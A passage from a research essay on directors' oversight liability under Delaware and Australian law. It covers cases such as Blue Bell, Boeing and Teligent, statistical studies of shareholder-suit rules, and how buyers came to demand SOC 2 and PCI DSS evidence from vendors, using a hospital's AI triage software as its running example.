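| Cencora (drug distribution) | Directors ignored suspiciously large opioid shipments | Settled for $111 million |
| Meta (social media) | Leaders shielded the chief executive after a data scandal | Settled for $190 million |
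| McDonald's (restaurants) | Leaders ignored sexual harassment | Court ended the case because the board had tried to fix the problem |
| eXp World Holdings (property sales) | The founder helped conceal sexual assaults by agents | Claim went forward in January 2026 |
| Teligent (generic drugs) | The board had no system for hearing about drug regulation | Claim went forward in September 2025 |

Most of these companies faced a specific legal obligation close to the centre of their business, and the main problem was never a faulty product that the company had bought. If a hospital's triage software failed, the harm to the public would resemble that in Blue Bell or Boeing, but the hospital's shareholders would still have to connect the vendor's failure to something the directors knew or refused to find out.

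Cencora settled a shareholder suit even though a federal court had held after a trial that the distributor complied with its legal obligations on opioids. The Court of Chancery had dismissed the shareholders' claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it on grounds that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance calls somewhat technical.

### Blue Bell

Blue Bell recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, but the trial court dismissed the suit because the company had sanitation manuals and its managers reported regularly to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit in 2019 (Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

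The case then stalled while a special litigation committee, a group the board appoints to decide what to do with a claim, investigated the outbreak. The committee decided the company should pursue the claims itself, but in 2024 it handed them back to the original shareholder's estate. Blue Bell argued that a $60 million settlement of another suit over the outbreak had released the claims, but a judge rejected that argument in December 2025.

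The trial opened on 24 February 2026. Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former chief executive, had earlier pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak. According to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026), Kruse testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food safety inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes. Under the 2019 ruling, however, minutes help directors only if the board had set up a way to be informed about food safety.

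Andy Kollman, Blue Bell's former quality control manager, gave more damaging testimony that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Kruse, then the CEO, stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Kollman had begun testing finished products after the US Army, an important customer, intervened. If his account is right, a customer can prompt a supplier to start testing, but the supplier may stop as soon as the results are unwelcome. A hospital that wants to know how triage software performs would therefore need a right to continuing results, including notice if the vendor stops testing.

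Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published a few days after the trial ended in late March, described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. News outlets had reported no judgment by early December. Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, said before the trial that a decision could give concrete guidance on what had been an "almost entirely theoretical source of liability". It could, for example, clarify what evidence proves bad faith, which earlier rulings have mostly discussed while assuming the complaint was true.

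The trial may have happened partly because of a gap in insurance. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have funded settlements of such claims at many other companies, and presents Blue Bell as an example of the risks of thin coverage. The settlement figures in the table are therefore a poor measure of what directors themselves stand to lose. The $237.5 million Boeing settlement was paid to the company, and where insurance funds such a payment, the directors may lose time and reputation but little money.

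### Boeing's two cases

Boeing is the best comparison in the record because shareholders sued its board twice over aircraft safety, the same judge ruled both times, and the board changed its oversight in between.

The first suit against Boeing's directors followed two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim proceed. The directors had received news reports about the causes of the first crash, and their minutes recorded that they discussed it and chose not to investigate. The suit settled for $237.5 million, and as part of the settlement Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and set detailed rules on what managers must report to the board.

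In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, explain that workers had removed the plug's bolts to repair an earlier defect and had not put them back. Nobody had recorded the removal. Shareholders obtained the board's papers and cited dozens of alleged red flags in them.

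Zurn (2026) dismissed the second suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, that August. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers described defects, poor record-keeping, debris left in aircraft and inexperienced staff, as well as what managers were doing about each. Zurn thought the shareholders' theory risked turning the depth of this reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The dismissal bars the shareholders from bringing the same claims again, according to Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026) of Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm that represented Boeing.

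The second case also bears on vendors. Spirit AeroSystems made about 70% of each 737 MAX, and Boeing's board received regular figures on defects in Spirit's work and the repairs they required. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment to support Spirit's finances and operations. The directors knew that a crucial vendor was delivering faulty work and kept buying from it, but they still won because managers were working on the problem and reporting on it to the board.

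Boeing's directors received a great deal of bad news, and the court counted that in their favour. This weakens the idea that directors are legally safer if they never see a test report. A hospital board that received figures on sepsis cases its triage software missed could likewise be fairly safe, provided managers were acting on the figures.

Directors' protection from oversight suits has limits. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarises the Boeing ruling as requiring that a red flag clearly signal illegality or imminent damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignore it, and that it relate closely to the harm that followed. Wachtell Lipton, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), quotes the requirement that a flag be "sufficiently similar" to the later disaster. For AI, this makes precise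 evidence riskier to ignore than vague evidence. A report that triage software misses a third of sepsis cases closely matches the deaths that might follow, while a general finding that the vendor has weak change controls probably does not. A director worried only about lawsuits would therefore prefer the vague report.

The board's papers also included an update from December 2023 showing that employees had made fewer reports through Boeing's safety hotline than the year before. Matera thinks directors should not ignore signs of failing monitoring, including an unexplained drop in alerts. The complaint cited the update, but the court still dismissed the claim, so judges may give such a signal less weight than Matera hopes.

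Regulators put more financial pressure on Boeing than shareholders did. To settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, the company agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. In a separate 2021 settlement over its supervision of suppliers, the Federal Aviation Administration set a civil penalty of about $27 million that could fall to $17 million if Boeing took corrective steps, including closer checks on suppliers' parts. This gave Boeing a more direct incentive to check its suppliers than any Caremark ruling has created.

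### TransUnion and Teligent

Directors can also avoid liability when a regulator claims that their company broke an order. TransUnion, a US credit bureau, agreed in a 2017 order with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to change how it marketed its products. The CFPB sued in 2022, alleging that the company had broken the order, and shareholders then sued the directors. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2024. The directors had monitored the company's efforts to comply and its disagreement with the CFPB over whether those efforts were enough, and the court did not treat a flawed effort as bad faith.

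Teligent's directors had made much less effort. The company sold creams and injectable drugs, and it had to follow Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules to make them. Between 2016 and 2021 the agency described worsening violations in its letters. The board had no committee responsible for FDA compliance, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings did not mention it. The company went bankrupt in October 2021. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick called the alleged facts "about as close to an utter failure as it gets" and let the claim proceed.

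Unusually, the injured company itself brought this case, through the court-appointed bankruptcy administrator who ran Teligent's successor. Most shareholders must first show, using a limited set of company records, that the board can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue. The company did not have to show this, and it had all of management's emails. Shareholders would rarely see emails like the one the chief scientific officer sent before a 2016 board meeting, arguing against a slide about an FDA inspection because "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going".

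Even with those emails, the administrator lost the other half of its claim against the directors, that they had ignored red flags. It needed evidence of what the directors had been told, and managers had chosen and framed that information. In November 2017, for instance, the chief executive told the board about an FDA letter but predicted no adverse effect on future approvals. McCormick thought the board seemed uninformed rather than consciously neglectful. The red-flags claim survived, however, against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who allegedly knew of the violations and failed to report them.

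Teligent hired one consulting firm to run a mock FDA audit, paid a second millions of dollars for remediation work, and used a third as an independent assessor. None of this protected the directors from the claim that they had no reporting system. The complaint alleged that the board never asked the first firm to attend a meeting and did not supervise its work, and McCormick noted that the complaint did not attribute the company's response to the board. Similarly, if a hospital group's staff commissioned an excellent test of its triage software but the board had no arrangement for hearing about patient safety, the test might save lives but would do little to protect the directors from such a claim.

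McCormick also limited the claims that a company can bring against its officers. The administrator had accused the officers of gross negligence, but McCormick dismissed that count because it was in substance a claim of failed oversight, which requires bad faith. This reduces the legal risk to the hospital's chief medical officer. The company might still sue over a grossly negligent decision to buy the software, but it would have to show bad faith to sue the officer for failing to monitor it afterwards.

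### What the cases reward

Across these cases, directors did well when the board had arranged to receive information about the company's main risks and had kept a record of receiving it. Law firms draw the same conclusion. Debevoise, for example, advises boards to document their engagement with reported risks as it happens. Companies therefore have a legal reason to collect documents about important risks, which may include risks from a vendor's software.

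It is less clear whether the documents have to be any good. Chancellor McCormick wrote that a court must look for some signs that a system works, not just that it exists. She cited earlier rulings in which companies with an audit committee and an outside auditor could still face a claim, including one company that had no meaningful controls. Sham oversight may therefore not protect directors. But Teligent allegedly had no system at all, so she did not have to decide how good a system must be. In B. Riley, by contrast, the court excused a system with known weaknesses.

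Suppose the hospital's patient safety committee could choose among three kinds of evidence on the triage software: the vendor's brochure, a SOC 2 report on the vendor's security controls, or an independent test of how often the software misses sepsis. A committee that looked only at the brochure might have trouble showing a serious effort, though other reports on patient harm could make up for it. Minutes showing that the committee reviewed the SOC 2 report would be much better evidence of effort, and a court that does not second-guess the quality of oversight would have little reason to point out that the report does not cover sepsis. Only the independent test would help patients directly, but it adds little to the directors' defence if they already have the SOC 2 report.

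The test is more useful to directors after something has gone wrong, because it is a convincing response to a report that patients have died. Boeing's board had been dealing with the aftermath of a disaster since its first case, which may explain the depth of its reporting. A company that has had no disaster has less reason to report in such depth.

### Lawsuits about AI

The August ruling on Boeing concerned manufacturing, so it did not fill the gap in Delaware rulings on AI that Bongiorno and colleagues had found in May. Shareholders are suing over AI, but mostly on grounds other than failed oversight. The *Duty of Oversight* page of the CLS Blue Sky Blog lists an October 2026 headline about a surge in AI-related securities suits, from the D&O Diary, a blog on directors' insurance and liability. In such suits, investors claim that a company misled them, for example by exaggerating what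 its AI could do. Another headline, from November, concerns a fiduciary challenge in Delaware to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, which seems to be about financing, not safety.

Shareholders' lawyers often follow a securities suit with a derivative suit over the same events, so the first important oversight claim about AI may begin with a statement to investors. Such a claim would give a company reason to have evidence for what it has said publicly about its AI, but that evidence could as easily be proof of revenue or customer numbers as safety tests. A hospital group that never described its triage software to investors would face little pressure from this kind of suit.

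The lack of a ruling is weak evidence of how a court would decide, because Caremark cases move slowly, as Blue Bell's did, and companies have used AI in important decisions for only a few years. Without a ruling, directors who worry about AI oversight today are reacting to lawyers' advice and to cases from other industries.

### Less access to records, and other states

The Caremark claims that succeeded after 2019 depended heavily on company records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets shareholders inspect certain books and records, and lawyers use it before suing to find out what directors knew. In the second Boeing case, Zurn ruled that the shareholders had to draft their complaint from those records alone. They could not use evidence from parallel litigation to get past a motion to dismiss (Today's General Counsel, *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility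 in Boeing Suit*, 2025).

Delaware narrowed section 220 in March 2025. Bloomberg Law describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some well-known companies leaving the state. Shareholders can now usually obtain formal documents, such as minutes and the materials directors received for meetings, but not emails. If a company has no minutes for the relevant period, a court can order it to produce an equivalent.

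Under the new limits, shareholders can still inspect a vendor's test report if it goes into the board's papers, so directors have a stronger reason to make those papers look thorough. A report that stays with the purchasing department or the chief medical officer is now much harder for a shareholder to find. Managers therefore have less to fear from having bad evidence, but also from having none. Bankrupt companies are an exception, since an administrator can read everything, as Teligent's did.

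Directors can also reduce their exposure by reincorporating the company in another state. Texas law presumes by statute that directors act in good faith, and according to Samantha Hale Crispin of the law firm Baker Botts, plaintiffs must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, and few investors in a large company own that much. Nevada similarly limits directors' personal liability to intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

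Shareholders of the travel company TripAdvisor challenged its planned move from Delaware to Nevada, arguing that it would unfairly benefit the directors and the controlling shareholder by reducing their exposure to lawsuits. The Court of Chancery accepted this argument at the dismissal stage. Morris James reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling and applied the business judgment rule to the decision to move. Directors who dislike Delaware's rules can therefore often propose leaving without proving in court that the move is fair.

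Because of these changes, directors face less exposure in 2026 than in the years just after the Blue Bell ruling. A Caremark claim already required bad faith, so the gap between Delaware's standard and Nevada's is narrower than the publicity about companies leaving Delaware suggests. The bigger practical differences are who may sue and what company records they can read before suing.

### Australia

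Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and a public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue them if they don't. ASIC does not have to prove bad faith or persuade the board to let the case proceed. A court can fine the director and ban them from managing companies, and the company is not allowed to reimburse the fine. A charter clause like Delaware's could not remove this liability.

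The 2011 case over Centro, a shopping centre group, applied this standard to directors who had relied on experts. They had approved accounts that classified roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Although management and a large accounting firm had done the work, the Federal Court found that the directors had breached their duty. They knew about the debts, and the court expected them to read the accounts carefully enough to notice the mistake. The court fined the chief executive only A$30,000 and imposed no penalty on the non-executive directors beyond declaring the breach.

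ASIC brought a broader oversight case in December 2022 against eleven current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino group. It alleged that they paid too little attention to the risk of money laundering and to the company's links with people reported to have criminal connections. Two former executives admitted breaches and accepted fines and temporary bans, and the case against the others went to trial in 2025. In Delaware, shareholders would have had to allege that the Star directors knowingly neglected their duty, and a board that received regular compliance reports would have had a strong defence from the start.

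Australian law is also stricter about the evidence that directors rely on. The Corporations Act presumes that relying on an expert or employee is reasonable only if the director did so in good faith and after independently assessing the information. Delaware's section 141(e) does not explicitly require such an assessment. Under the Australian rule, a hospital company director who accepted a SOC 2 report as proof that triage software was safe could be asked whether they had noticed what the report covered. That gives the director a reason to ask for a test of how often the software misses sepsis, though after Centro they could expect a light penalty for not asking.

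## Statistical studies of firms facing more or less threat of shareholder suits

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states passed universal demand laws, which make derivative suits harder to bring. If the threat of these suits makes companies more careful, companies in those states should become less careful once the laws pass. Researchers in finance and accounting have treated the laws as a natural experiment, a change that affects some firms and not others for reasons outside the firms' control. Their findings bear on whether directors fear these suits enough to act differently.

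### Universal demand laws

Shareholders are supposed to ask the board to sue before they bring a derivative suit, a request that lawyers call a demand. Delaware and many other states excuse them if the board could not judge the request impartially. A universal demand law removes that exception. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) explain in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* that directors rarely agree to sue, since they are often the defendants, and that after they refuse, a judge typically follows their decision and dismisses the suit. Universal demand laws make directors' duties harder to enforce without changing the duties themselves.

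A company follows the law of the state that chartered it, wherever its headquarters are. Two hospital groups on the same street can face different rules if one is chartered in Rhode Island, which passed its law in 2005, and the other in Delaware. Researchers can therefore compare companies that share a local economy but operate under different rules.

### A worked example

Suppose injuries per 100 workers rose from 4.0 to 4.4 at companies in states that passed a new law, and from 5.0 to 5.1 over the same years at companies in states that didn't. The law may not explain the whole 0.4 rise, because injuries may have risen everywhere. Researchers using a method called difference-in-differences subtract the 0.1 rise in states without the law and attribute the remaining 0.3 to the law. The method compares changes, so the two groups don't need to start at the same level.

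The method requires parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the groups moved together before the law passed. If injuries in the adopting states were already rising by 0.3 more than elsewhere, the law had no effect and the estimate is wrong. Staggered adoption dates help because a single event such as a recession is less likely to coincide with every state's law.

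### Workplace injuries and pollution

Of the outcomes researchers have studied, workplace safety is the closest to patient safety, because boards can oversee both and regulators set rules for both. In a doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays on Corporate Policy in Workplace Safety and Health*, Wang (2021) found that safety got worse at companies in states that passed the laws. The decline was larger at companies with weak governance, and in industries with little competition, few union members or low-skilled workers. Gong, Guo and Wang (2023) later published a study based on the same laws, *Shareholder litigation and workplace safety*. The pattern Wang found in 2021 makes sense if lawsuits matter most where nobody else monitors the company. If so, a hospital group that already answers to health regulators and a nurses' union would react less to a change in shareholders' rights.

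*Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) estimates a much larger effect, with greenhouse gas emissions 48% higher after the laws. That is a surprisingly large effect for a procedural rule about who decides to sue. The effect was also weaker in high-emission industries, where boards would have the most reason to worry about pollution. Ahmed and Mertzanis take this as a sign that such companies face other constraints, which is possible, but the estimate needs support from a different method.

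*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) provides better evidence because it doesn't rely on universal demand laws. It studies the effects of *Gantler v. Stephens*, the January 2009 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors. The case concerned managers who allegedly obstructed the sale of their company, so concern about workplace injuries did not prompt the ruling.

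Shen and colleagues used a federal regulator's injury records for individual workplaces from 2006 to 2011. They matched each workplace of a Delaware company with a similar one in the same industry owned by a company chartered elsewhere. In the two years after the ruling, injury rates at the Delaware companies fell by about 8% to 11% relative to the others. Injury rates in the two groups had followed the same trend in the three years before the ruling.

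The drop was larger at companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board. This supports the legal explanation, because executives who were also directors already owed these duties before 2009. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how profits, share returns or employment changed around the financial crisis, the obvious rival explanation. But the ruling applied to every Delaware company on the same day, so anything else that affected those companies in 2009 could have contributed to the drop.

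The effect was also stronger at firms that already had a company-wide risk management programme, and weaker at firms short of money. Legal exposure may therefore have made executives enforce existing rules. For the hospital group, this suggests that a chief medical officer who feared a lawsuit might question the triage vendor harder if the hospital already had a process for reviewing vendors, but might not create one if it didn't.

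### Disclosure and governance

Bourveau and colleagues found that companies told investors more, not less, after the threat of suits fell. They studied US public companies between 1995 and 2007 and measured three kinds of voluntary disclosure:

- The frequency of managers' earnings forecasts rose by about 12% on the main measure.
- The section of the annual report in which managers discuss results grew by about 7%.
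- Voluntary reports to the securities regulator between regular filings became about 8% more frequent.

The additional forecasts included both good and bad news, and forecasts became more precise. The increase came from companies that had faced a relatively high risk of derivative suits before the laws. Disclosure did not change significantly at companies with a lower risk.

Bourveau and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase. Managers who publish a forecast risk a suit if it proves wrong, so they forecast more freely when suits are harder to bring. Shareholders who lose the ability to sue may also ask for more information so they can monitor managers another way. The increase was concentrated among companies whose institutional investors each held small stakes, which fits the second explanation.

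Both explanations cast some doubt on the idea that liability leads firms to produce evidence. A listed AI developer whose directors feared lawsuits might publish fewer claims about how safely its models will behave, because any claim could turn out to be false. The comparison with earnings forecasts is loose, since a test result records something that has already happened. But a promise that triage software will catch sepsis in a new hospital is much like a forecast.

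*Shareholder Protection and the Cost of Capital* (Houston, Lin and Xie, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion about information. Using data from 1985 to 2013, it found that companies' information got worse after the laws and that investors charged them more for capital. The two studies' samples provide evidence about different sets of states. Data on earnings forecasts began only in 1998, so Bourveau and colleagues' findings on forecasts depend on the last five states to pass a law.

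Ian Appel, a finance scholar, wrote the governance study that others in this field cite most. According to Bourveau and colleagues, he found that after the laws, companies added more provisions that protect managers from removal, such as classified boards, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year. This finding is directly about board conduct, but it shows how secure directors are in their seats, not how closely they monitor risks.

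Successful suits can also change the sued company's board, even if they don't affect other companies. Bourveau and colleagues cite research in which more than 80% of derivative settlements included governance reforms, as Boeing's did.

### Contradictory results

Two papers disagree about how a lower threat of shareholder suits affects corporate social responsibility scores, which rate how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. Both use a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, that made it harder for investors to sue. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility* combines the ruling with universal demand laws and reports that scores fell. *Does shareholder litigation risk promote or hinder corporate social responsibility?* uses the ruling alone and reports a significant improvement, which it attributes to managers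 feeling safer in their jobs and planning further ahead.

Results on company value conflict too. According to The National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?*, Nguyen, Phan and Lee found that companies became more valuable after the laws. This is hard to reconcile with Houston and colleagues' results, because a company that pays more for capital should be worth less, other things being equal.

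The threat of suits may also discourage experiments. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* compares matched companies and finds that those in states that adopted laws making shareholder suits harder to bring went on to spend more on research and produce more valuable patents. A hospital board that fears a lawsuit over triage software can decline to buy it, or wait until other hospitals have used it for a few years, which is simpler than demanding a test from the vendor. Either choice reduces the directors' exposure without creating demand for safety evidence.

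### Did the laws reduce lawsuits at all?

Most of this research assumes that universal demand laws made derivative suits rarer. Appel found that filings fell by a third. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Toynbee, 2021) casts doubt on this assumption. It describes a study in which Toynbee and three other accounting researchers collected derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant change after states adopted the laws. Suits in the adopting states were rare both before and after. The differences that did appear between states seemed to come from non-parallel trends.

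Toynbee gives several reasons why the laws might have had little effect. If the board refuses a shareholder's demand, the shareholder can still argue in court that the refusal was improper. States usually passed the requirement as one item in a broad revision of their corporate law, and there is little sign that legislators or lawyers thought it important. Some states did not enforce it.

Even if the number of suits stayed the same, directors might have relaxed because they believed the risk had fallen. The four researchers therefore tested whether the laws affected accounting choices, voluntary disclosure, executive pay and governance. Some of these appeared to change, but small adjustments to the statistical model altered the results, and many of the outcomes had begun to shift before the laws passed. The published version, *The need to validate exogenous shocks* by Donelson, Kettell and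 colleagues, reports no evidence that the laws affected any of these areas.

This criticism applies most directly to Bourveau and colleagues' study of disclosure. They found no earlier trends, but their check isolates only the year before each law, so it could miss a slow drift. But Donelson and colleagues' data begin in 1996, after about ten of the 23 states had passed their laws. Appel's data go back to 1987, before the first law, so the earliest laws may have reduced suits even if the later ones did not.

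Donelson and colleagues did not test injuries or emissions. But if derivative suits were rare in these states all along, it is hard to see why making them harder to bring would change so much. The number of studies is also a problem. Toynbee counts more than twenty recent papers that use the laws in this way. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a law with no effect would still appear to affect about one outcome in twenty, and journals are more likely to publish that result than the null results.

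Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that executives and directors made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares after the laws, and sold more before bad earnings news. The effect was stronger at smaller companies and where large investors monitored less. This result is easier to believe than the one on emissions, because insider trading is a breach of loyalty from which a particular person profits, and derivative suits exist to recover that kind of gain. But insider trading is very different from neglecting to ask about a vendor's test results.

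### How to test the Blue Bell ruling

Researchers could apply Shen and colleagues' design to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on Blue Bell, the ice cream maker. They would count safety committees, compliance staff or reports to the board at companies chartered in Delaware before and after June 2019, and compare the change with the change at companies chartered elsewhere. This would test Shiman's argument that boards changed their practices because the law seemed to have become stricter.

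The comparison would be harder than the one for 2009. The Covid-19 pandemic began about nine months after the ruling and changed how every company handled safety, though perhaps no differently for Delaware companies. National law firms also advise boards in every state, so a director of a Texas company probably read the same warnings as a director of a Delaware one. If both responded, the comparison would understate the ruling's effect. Shen and colleagues found no significant spillover to other states in the first two years after the 2009 ruling, but they measured injuries, which take more effort to change than a committee's charter.

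The number of committees would also be a poor measure of whether directors learned anything. A better measure would be how often board papers covered the company's main safety risk, but researchers can't see those papers unless a lawsuit makes them public, and companies that end up in court are not typical.

### Oversight suits and suppliers

Universal demand laws affect every kind of derivative suit. Toynbee reports that standalone derivative suits most often concern excessive pay, bad mergers and deals between a company and its insiders. Directors in states that adopt the laws could therefore worry less mainly about suits on those subjects. The average effect of the laws can't show how directors respond to the threat of a Caremark claim, which is rarer and harder to win.

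The companies also differ from the hospital group in the example. Delaware never passed a universal demand law, so its companies are in the comparison group and the measured effects are for companies chartered elsewhere. In Bourveau and colleagues' data, those companies were smaller than the rest and had steadier earnings before the laws. A large Delaware hospital group might respond more strongly, because shareholders' lawyers have more to gain from suing it, or less strongly, because it already has its own lawyers and committees.

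Research on data breaches is more relevant to software purchases, but it concerns disclosure laws rather than the threat of shareholder suits. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* finds that companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after states began requiring them to disclose breaches. The laws' effect on shareholders' risk was weaker for companies that had already acted. The laws gave shareholders no new right to sue, so the pressure may have come from customers and publicity as much as from investors.

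These studies measure injuries at a company's own workplaces, its emissions, its forecasts and its insiders' trades, but not what it asks of its suppliers. A hospital group that felt more exposed to shareholder suits could train its triage nurses, have a doctor review every low-priority rating or switch the triage software off at night. A statistical study would record the improvement in patient safety, even though nobody had asked the software vendor anything. To find out whether the threat of suits changes what companies ask of vendors, researchers would need purchasing records from before and after a change in the law, showing how many contracts required independent test results and who in the company had insisted on them.

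## How buyers came to demand security evidence from vendors

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for what AI safety advocates hope buyers will do. A company that buys online software usually gives the vendor its data or access to its computers, but can't inspect the vendor's defences. Over about thirty years, buyers have learned to ask for an outside auditor's report. Shareholders have also sued directors over several large breaches, mostly since 2014. Much of the demand for proof from vendors came before these suits, so fear of lawsuits probably didn't cause it.

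### An accounting report becomes a sales requirement

The first widely used report came from accounting. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published an auditing standard called SAS 70. When a company hired an outside firm to do work such as payroll, the company's auditor needed to know whether the outside firm's figures were reliable. One SAS 70 report could serve the auditors of all the outside firm's customers. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, including those at outside firms. This made SAS 70 reports more valuable.

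Buyers then began to use the report to choose data centres as well. Mike Klein, the president of a hosting company, recounts that customers were "desperate for some objective data center criteria" and made a SAS 70 audit a condition of purchase. Operators responded by paying for audits, but each wrote its own list of things for the auditor to check. Klein had seen lists ranging from 11 to 49 items, and some operators advertised the audit after failing parts of their own list.

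Vendors also called themselves "SAS 70 certified", although the accounting firm PwC pointed out that SAS 70 was neither a certification nor a test. It covered only the processing of financial transactions, so a data centre with a clean report could still be poorly protected against hackers. According to *Cloud Security Beyond SAS 70*, the research firm Gartner called the way vendors sold these reports "deceptive and harmful".

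The AICPA replaced SAS 70 in June 2011, partly because of this misuse, according to Mondaq's *The Death of SAS70*. It kept one report for financial controls, now called SOC 1, and created SOC 2 for security and related matters. Chris Halterman, who chaired the AICPA task force on the criteria that SOC 2 uses, explained in Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) that customers had often asked for SAS 70 reports on matters the standard did not cover. He also attributed the change to several prominent control failures and more attention to controls from "regulators, boards of directors and others charged with governance".

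That remark is the best evidence in this history that boards helped create the demand. It comes from someone with an interest in the new product, though, and it doesn't mention lawsuits. Directors can ask about a supplier's controls simply because a failure would cost the company money.

### How many buyers ask

Data centres, hosting firms and cloud providers produced most of the early SOC 2 reports. PwC's *Demystifying SOC 2 reporting* describes how banks, asset managers and insurers followed as customers asked for more openness from their vendors. KPMG (2024), the UK arm of the accounting firm, studied more than 400 of its own reports on service providers' controls and counted 80% more in 2023 than in 2021. SOC 2 reports alone rose by 23% in 2023. Some of this growth may reflect KPMG winning clients from its rivals.

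Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, found that 29% of S&P 500 companies received SOC audits of some kind, and that companies whose business depended more on technology were more likely to have one. The 29% counts companies that undergo an audit, usually to satisfy their customers. The share that require one from suppliers could be much higher or lower.

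Schellman, an audit firm that sells SOC 2 examinations, comes closer to measuring demand in its survey *The Rise of SOC 2*. The survey found that 90% of companies had undergone a SOC 2 examination or planned to, but only 62% of those would demand one from their own partners. That is about 56% of all the companies surveyed, and respondents to an audit firm's survey may be unusually interested in audits. A Schellman employee called the pattern "almost like it's a one-way expectation". So the hospital group's triage software vendor might give it a SOC 2 report without asking for one from the developer whose model the vendor rents.

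Most companies also send vendors security questionnaires. CBIZ's *2024 SOC Benchmarking Report* (2024) cites Cyentia Institute research in which 84% of companies used them, some with more than 2,500 questions. Only 34% of the staff who manage supplier risk found them useful, since vendors answer the questions themselves and can describe their controls generously. CBIZ sells audits that compete with questionnaires, but the gap between use and usefulness is wide enough to suggest that many companies send them mainly to have a record that they asked.

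The AICPA also tried to sell a report that suited directors better. In 2016 it proposed an examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme, which *Journal of Accountancy* described as a framework for managers to use and accountants to report on. Its intended readers included directors and investors. The AICPA launched it in 2017 as SOC for Cybersecurity, but companies adopted it far less than SOC 2, according to *SOC for Cybersecurity SOC 2® for Service Organizations* (2024). If boards had been buying protection from lawsuits, an independent report on their own company's defences should have sold well, but companies mostly bought the report that helped them win customers.

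### The card networks and the Target breach

The strictest demand for security evidence came from the payment card networks. In December 2004 they issued a joint standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop that accepts cards agrees to the standard in its contract with its bank, and the networks can fine the bank if the shop does not comply. The standard also requires shops to keep track of the suppliers that handle card data and check whether those suppliers comply.

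Klein, who was critical of the accountants' reports, called the card industry's audit "rigorous and prescriptive". The card networks write the list of controls, whereas a data centre under SAS 70 wrote its own. Few shops can stop accepting cards, and the networks don't depend on any one shop, so the networks could require the audit without a statute or a threat to directors.

Passing the audit did not make a company safe, though. The retailer Target passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013. Between late November and mid-December, criminals stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from it. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, a kind of supplier few purchasing managers would have considered a security risk. After the breach, buyers had reason to question any supplier with a login to their systems, not only those that stored their data.

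The consequences of the breach for Target's leaders came outside court. The chief executive resigned in May 2014, and a firm that advises institutional investors recommended voting against seven of the ten directors, though they kept their seats. Such pressure could lead a board to ask about suppliers even without the Caremark duty.

### Suits against directors after breaches

Shareholders brought derivative suits over many of the largest breaches. The six best-known cases ended as follows.

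| Company | Breach | Outcome in court | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyndham (hotels) | Three intrusions, 2008 to 2010 | Dismissed in 2014 | None |
| Target (retail) | 40 million cards, 2013 | Dismissed in 2016 | None |
| Home Depot (retail) | 56 million cards, 2014 | Dismissed in 2016, settled on appeal in 2017 | Up to $1.125 million in lawyers' fees |
| Yahoo (internet) | All 3 billion accounts, 2013, and a second breach in 2014 | Settled in 2019 | $29 million, from insurers |
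| Marriott (hotels) | Guest database, discovered in 2018 | Dismissed in 2021 | None |
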